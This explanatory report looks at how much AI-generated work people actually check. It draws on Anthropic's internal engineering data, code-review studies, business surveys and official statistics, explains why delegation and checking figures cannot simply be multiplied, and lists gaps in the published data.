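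Reading time can also be far too low an estimate of checking time. The lawyer in the earlier example could read her one-page contract summary in about two minutes, but comparing it with the whole forty-page contract would take over an hour at the same speed, assuming 400 words per page. Looking up the sources for a short research memo can take even longer. Someone who has time to read all of AI's output may therefore have far too little time to check it.

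Wilmers and colleagues also tracked what happened to code after engineers committed it. They compared agent-written and hand-written code that the same engineer committed to the same directory in the same month, which makes it less likely that the results reflect agents working on easier projects. They measured how much code people deleted within 90 days, how much they removed in bug fixes, and how often they reverted changes. They found no significant difference in deletions or reversals.

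This is reassuring about the code, but it doesn't show how much checking the code needed. The comparison starts after a commit, so agents may have written code as good as the engineers' own, or engineers may have caught the extra faults before committing it. If people read agent-written code less closely, its faults could also take longer to find, and some may not have been found within 90 days.

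When output grows, even a constant rate of faults can strain people's capacity to deal with them. Anthropic's engineers now make 5.1 times as many commits per person as in December 2025. If people have to revert 2% of commits, an engineer who goes from 100 commits to 510 goes from causing two reversals to about ten. Agents seem to account for part of the growth, since 192 engineers who adopted them produced much more code afterwards, compared with 74 who hadn't. Wilmers and colleagues caution that engineers chose when to adopt agents, and that more code isn't necessarily better.

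### How far this applies to other workplaces

Anthropic's staff are very unusual, although the company suggests that its experience could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. Technical employees make up 56% of its workforce, and one employee described constant pressure to "use Claude for everything". A typical Claude Code session among customers has four turns of 2,400 words each and would take 38 minutes to read. The 6.4 million words a week per person in engineering and research at Anthropic would fill about 660 such sessions. Most American workers don't use AI for their jobs in a given week.

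Anthropic also has few employees for its size, with two to four times the revenue per employee that Google and Meta had at the same age, according to 박. A company that uses AI but has more employees relative to its revenue would have more people available to check the output. Anthropic also sells the product it is studying. It published only charts and totals, so outsiders can't recalculate the reading times or try other definitions of output.

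A typical office probably has much less AI output to read than Anthropic does, but it may also have fewer quick ways to check it. Engineers can run a test suite in minutes, but no equivalent program can check whether a letter to a customer describes her complaint correctly.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides some evidence that checking time runs short elsewhere. It analyses 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 companies that use an engineering analytics platform. The companies adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at recent adopters with those at the other companies. Agents made coding more productive, but only part of the gain turned into more finished software, because review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of code updates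 needed revision.

The longer reviews may partly reflect time spent waiting in queues, but the extra comments and revisions suggest that reviewers were still looking for problems. By contrast, at the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a written human review fell by almost half. A company that runs short of reviewers can let changes wait or let more through with less scrutiny, so neither the length of reviews nor the share of changes reviewed is enough to measure the shortage.

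The capacity to check AI output also depends on skill. In an earlier study of Anthropic's staff, some employees worried that relying on Claude would weaken the deeper skills they need to write and critique code. The chemical plant inspector who built a monitoring program with AI, an Anthropic customer, couldn't have reviewed its code however much time he had. People who can review code might do it more slowly if they lose skill. If a change that used to take a reviewer 20 minutes to understand now takes her 30, she can check 20 changes in ten hours, down from 30 changes.

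## Whether the figures can be combined into a share of AI work that is checked

Multiplying a figure for delegation by a figure for checking does not give the amount of AI work that nobody checks, even when the same people answered both questions. In Sonar's survey, developers estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they commit, and 52% of them did not completely agree that they always check such code. The product is 22%, but this is not the share of committed code that is unchecked AI code, because the 52% is a share of developers, who may still check most of the AI code they commit.

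That is almost certainly too high. The careful and careless assumptions applied earlier to Sonar's answers would give 6% or 14%. Most other pairs of figures are less well matched than these.

### What the calculation assumes

Multiplying the two figures works only if they cover the same people, use the same unit of work and are based on the same definition of checking. The answers must also be accurate, and people must check AI output at the same rate regardless of who produced it or what kind of work it is.

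Most pairs of figures can't be combined because they describe different people. McKinsey's 27%, the share of respondents who said that employees review all generative AI output, comes from organisations in 101 countries in July 2024. The 6.3% of working hours that involve AI comes from American workers in spring 2026. Multiplying 6.3% by the remaining 73% of McKinsey's respondents gives 4.6%, which doesn't describe any actual group of workers.

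Changing the definition of a check can also change the result substantially. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed 68% of pull requests in April 2026 if a bare approval counts as a review, but only about 21% if the reviewer has to write something.

The developers in METR's study believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and people may judge their own checking no more accurately. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which followed people's problem-solving over three waves, found a gap of 32.2 percentage points between their confidence that they could verify AI output and their actual competence.

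Checking isn't spread evenly either. In Choi and Xie's study, experienced accountants intervened more when the software's confidence was low. AI's errors can also be concentrated in certain tasks. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated firms, tested a model that scored 92.7% across all workflows but only 31.9% on reconciliation, which involves finding discrepancies in accounts. Staff who checked everything except the reconciliations could have a high checking rate and still pass on most of the model's mistakes.

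### Ten workers and a thousand outputs

Sonar's 48% is a share of developers, but an estimate of unchecked code needs a share of code. These can be very far apart, as a team of ten workers shows:

| | Workers | Outputs each | Total outputs | Outputs checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 9 | 20 | 180 | 180 |
| Checks nothing | 1 | 820 | 820 | 0 |
| **Team** | **10** | | **1,000** | **180** |

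In this team, 90% of workers always check their outputs, but they produce only 18% of the total. If instead the tenth worker checked everything and the other nine checked nothing, 10% of workers would always check and 82% of outputs would be checked.

The gap depends on whether the people who produce the most also check the most. If worker *i* produces *nᵢ* outputs and checks a share *cᵢ* of them, the share of all outputs checked is

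Σ *nᵢcᵢ* / Σ *nᵢ* = *c̄* + cov(*n*, *c*) / *n̄*,

where *c̄* is the average worker's checking rate, *n̄* is the average number of outputs, and the covariance is negative if heavy producers check less than others. In the team of ten, *c̄* is 90%, and the covariance term takes away 72 percentage points. A survey about checking estimates *c̄*, and usage logs can show *n*. Finding the covariance requires both numbers for the same people.

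In real repositories, a few very active accounts similarly lower the overall review rate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed pull requests in 2,135 public repositories, mostly from AI developers. It singled out 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied. In June 2026, these accounts produced 15% of all merged pull requests, and another person reviewed only 20% of theirs, compared with 77% of everyone else's. Including them lowers the overall review rate from 77% to 68%. The paper identified these accounts by volume alone, so their pull requests aren't necessarily AI's work.

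Whether AI code appears to get less review than other code depends on how repositories are weighted. With the 42 accounts excluded, people reviewed 71% of the June pull requests with traces of AI and 79% of those without. But when Bodkin and colleagues averaged the repositories' rates, giving more weight to those with more active contributors, both figures were 78%. The eight-point gap therefore seems to come from projects that merge many AI changes for the number of people working on them.

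### What the figures can still establish

Figures that can't be multiplied may still set limits on how much AI work goes unchecked. If AI produced a share *a* of a company's documents and people checked a share *k* of all its documents, then unchecked AI documents make up at least the larger of 0 and *a* − *k* of the total, and at most the smaller of *a* and 1 − *k*. For example, if AI produced 60% of the documents and people checked 70% of all documents, unchecked AI documents could make up anywhere from 0 to 30% of the total. If people checked only 30%, the range would be 30% to 60%.

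A limit on how much any one person produces also helps to estimate the share of work that is checked. In the team of ten, the worker who checks nothing produces 8.2 times the average. If nobody in a similar team produced more than twice the average, one such worker could account for at most 20% of outputs, so at least 80% would be checked. For Sonar's developers, the same limit wouldn't guarantee that any AI code was checked, because the 52% who don't always check could have produced all of it.

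Bodkin and colleagues put the AI share of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026 between 16.7% and 16.8%, averaged across repositories. This narrow range reflects only their uncertainty about whether some branch names indicate an agent. They missed AI code that left no trace, so the true share could be much higher.

Comparisons over time within one source avoid many of these problems if the definitions stay the same. Bodkin and colleagues found that the review rate for pull requests without traces of AI barely changed, from 77% in early 2024 to 79% in June 2026. Over the same period, the number of comments on particular lines fell by more than half, from 3.96 to 1.82 per thousand lines of reviewed code. This is partly because pull requests got longer. By the study's figures, the average number of these comments per reviewed pull request fell by about a quarter, from about 1.4 to 1.1.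 The fall in comments per line was almost as large in the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, so new projects joining the data can't explain it, but better code or automated reviewers that comment first could.

Comparisons of AI and human work in the same repositories also depend on the unit. In June 2026, reviewers left 21% fewer comments per line on pull requests with traces of AI than on the others, but about 1.1 comments per pull request on both kinds, because the AI ones were longer. Reviewers therefore seem to engage with each change about equally, but they might read the AI code less closely. The comparison group almost certainly includes some AI code too, because the typical regular contributor with no detected AI use submitted 2.3 times as much code as in early 2024, which would be a remarkable increase without AI.

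### What official surveys ask

Government surveys ask about AI in increasing detail but rarely ask whether people check its work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) lists 15 business functions and asks whether companies used AI in each. In one of the few official questions about delegation, it also asks whether AI performed tasks that employees used to do, and whether the number of such tasks was small, moderate or large. One of the 15 functions is quality management, but that means using AI to check other things, and no question covers people checking AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the supplementary AI questions ran from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026.

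Britain's statistics office, the ONS (2026), sent businesses 18 questions about AI in June, covering investment, training, headcount and which roles AI affects most. Businesses could name AI's accuracy as a factor in their use of it, but the ONS didn't ask whether anyone checks that accuracy. The Irish version of the EU's common business survey, the CSO's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), asks what kinds of AI a company uses, for what purposes and how it acquired them, but doesn't ask about checking. Other EU countries use comparable surveys, although some may have added questions.

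*Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026), an official survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does cover human input or checking when businesses use AI. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 private businesses between February and May 2025. Of the 700 that used AI, 67% reported "significant input or checking" by people, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none.

A business whose staff write long, careful instructions and never read the results could truthfully report significant input, so the 67% can't be read as a checking rate. Interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, and DSIT acknowledges that this misses AI that staff use without telling anyone. DSIT also prints the wording of a different question under the chart of the results, so readers can't see exactly what the interviewers asked.

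DSIT's follow-up interviews suggest the checking is fairly informal. Most businesses said someone always reviews AI output, but this was usually left to the person who had used the AI, and only a few had a set procedure. One large company used ChatGPT mainly to save time and thought no oversight was required.

DSIT's next survey, the *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), doesn't seem to have followed this up. It introduced ten questions on AI, and their names refer to use, automated decisions, training data, policies and regulation.

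It is also hard to find a survey that has repeated a question about checking in the same words. McKinsey dropped its question after 2024. By contrast, ONS data on adoption show that the share of British businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026. But adoption series can break too. The Census Bureau changed the wording of its question, so Poleg, who charts the American series on his website, shows the results from the old and new wordings separately. For checking, the closest thing to a long series comes from code repositories, where researchers can apply today's definition to old records.

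### Gaps in the published data

Very little is known about how AI output is checked when companies' software sends requests automatically. Anthropic's data on such requests don't cover what happens after the answer leaves its product. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) looked at the companies' side and found that 74% of survey respondents have people evaluate their agents' output, while 52% use an AI model as a judge. In some of the cases it describes, the judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. But the 74% is a share of respondents and doesn't show what share of responses people check. A team whose experts test an agent thoroughly before launch could count the same as one whose experts approve every action.

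Most of the detailed evidence is about software work. The evidence from other fields consists of court decisions about failed checks, one accounting software company's records and the FRC's account of audit firms' procedures. DSIT's survey excluded public administration, education, health and social work, so even the official figure on input and checking does not cover hospitals or schools.

Geographical coverage is also uneven. The Melbourne–KPMG study covered 47 countries, but most of the worker surveys published in 2026 are American. International statistical bodies are still working out how to define AI and ask about its use. The *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence through household surveys* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, recommends that countries adopt a common definition of AI and ask only about use that people are aware of. Under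 that rule, someone who corrects an automatic transcript without realising that AI produced it would count as neither a user nor a checker.

How thoroughly work is checked is harder to measure than how much of it is checked. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that one company may count a quick glance as human review while another counts only a detailed audit.

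The biggest gap in the data is how often people miss AI's errors. Chan and colleagues note that little such data exists for AI companies, which record their work in more detail than most. The best figures come from experiments in which researchers knew where the problems were, such as the one in which Anthropic's vendor showed testers dangerous commands. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests planting known errors in otherwise verified work, similar to the simulated emergencies used at nuclear reactors. Published worker surveys and usage logs don't provide a comparable measure of how often people catch errors in ordinary office work.

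### Whether rough figures are good enough

The figures are still useful for some purposes. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers are falling behind needs a trend more than an exact level, and a biased measure can show a trend if the bias stays roughly constant. In the earlier example of people who forget checks or claim false ones, the survey understated the fall in checking by half but still showed a fall.

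Whether checking seems to be improving or getting worse can depend on the measure, so someone could choose a measure to support either conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects reviewed a growing share of agents' pull requests, while Bodkin and colleagues found fewer comments per line.

Better data would also take time that businesses may not want to give. In the pilot for the UK Business Data Survey, interviews averaged almost 25 minutes against a target of 20, so DSIT cut questions. It eventually completed 4,514 interviews from a list of 126,315 businesses. A question about checking would have to replace another question or risk putting off more respondents. In the American survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses each round, a 15-second question would take respondents more than 800 hours in total if everyone answered. New questions also need testing and approval. The U.S.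 Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* records that the White House budget office approved the AI supplement on condition that the bureau submit the final questions after testing how people understood them.

Privacy is a more serious objection to detailed measurement. Chan and colleagues propose software that classifies what AI researchers have on their screens, which would show how long the researchers spend reviewing AI output. They acknowledge that employees may object to it, and they expect companies to be reluctant to publish how many defects got past review. Some of the data might therefore go only to auditors or governments.

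Chan and colleagues still think companies should start collecting such data, because decisions about oversight depend on it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *comments on revision to the annual integrated economic survey* also call for official statistics on AI, though mainly to understand adoption and productivity. Bodkin and colleagues are less confident in metrics. They point out that nobody has established how far a review rate can fall before people stop understanding the work, and that stable figures don't prove anyone understands it now. They would rather have auditors question the people responsible.

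*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that unstructured human review of a stronger AI system makes the results worse while giving false assurance. This doesn't apply to a lawyer who can confirm in court records whether a case exists. It is more plausible where reviewers have only their own judgment to rely on. If AI gets 95 of 100 answers right, and a reviewer corrects two of the five mistakes but changes four right answers to wrong ones, accuracy falls to 93% even though a person has checked every answer.
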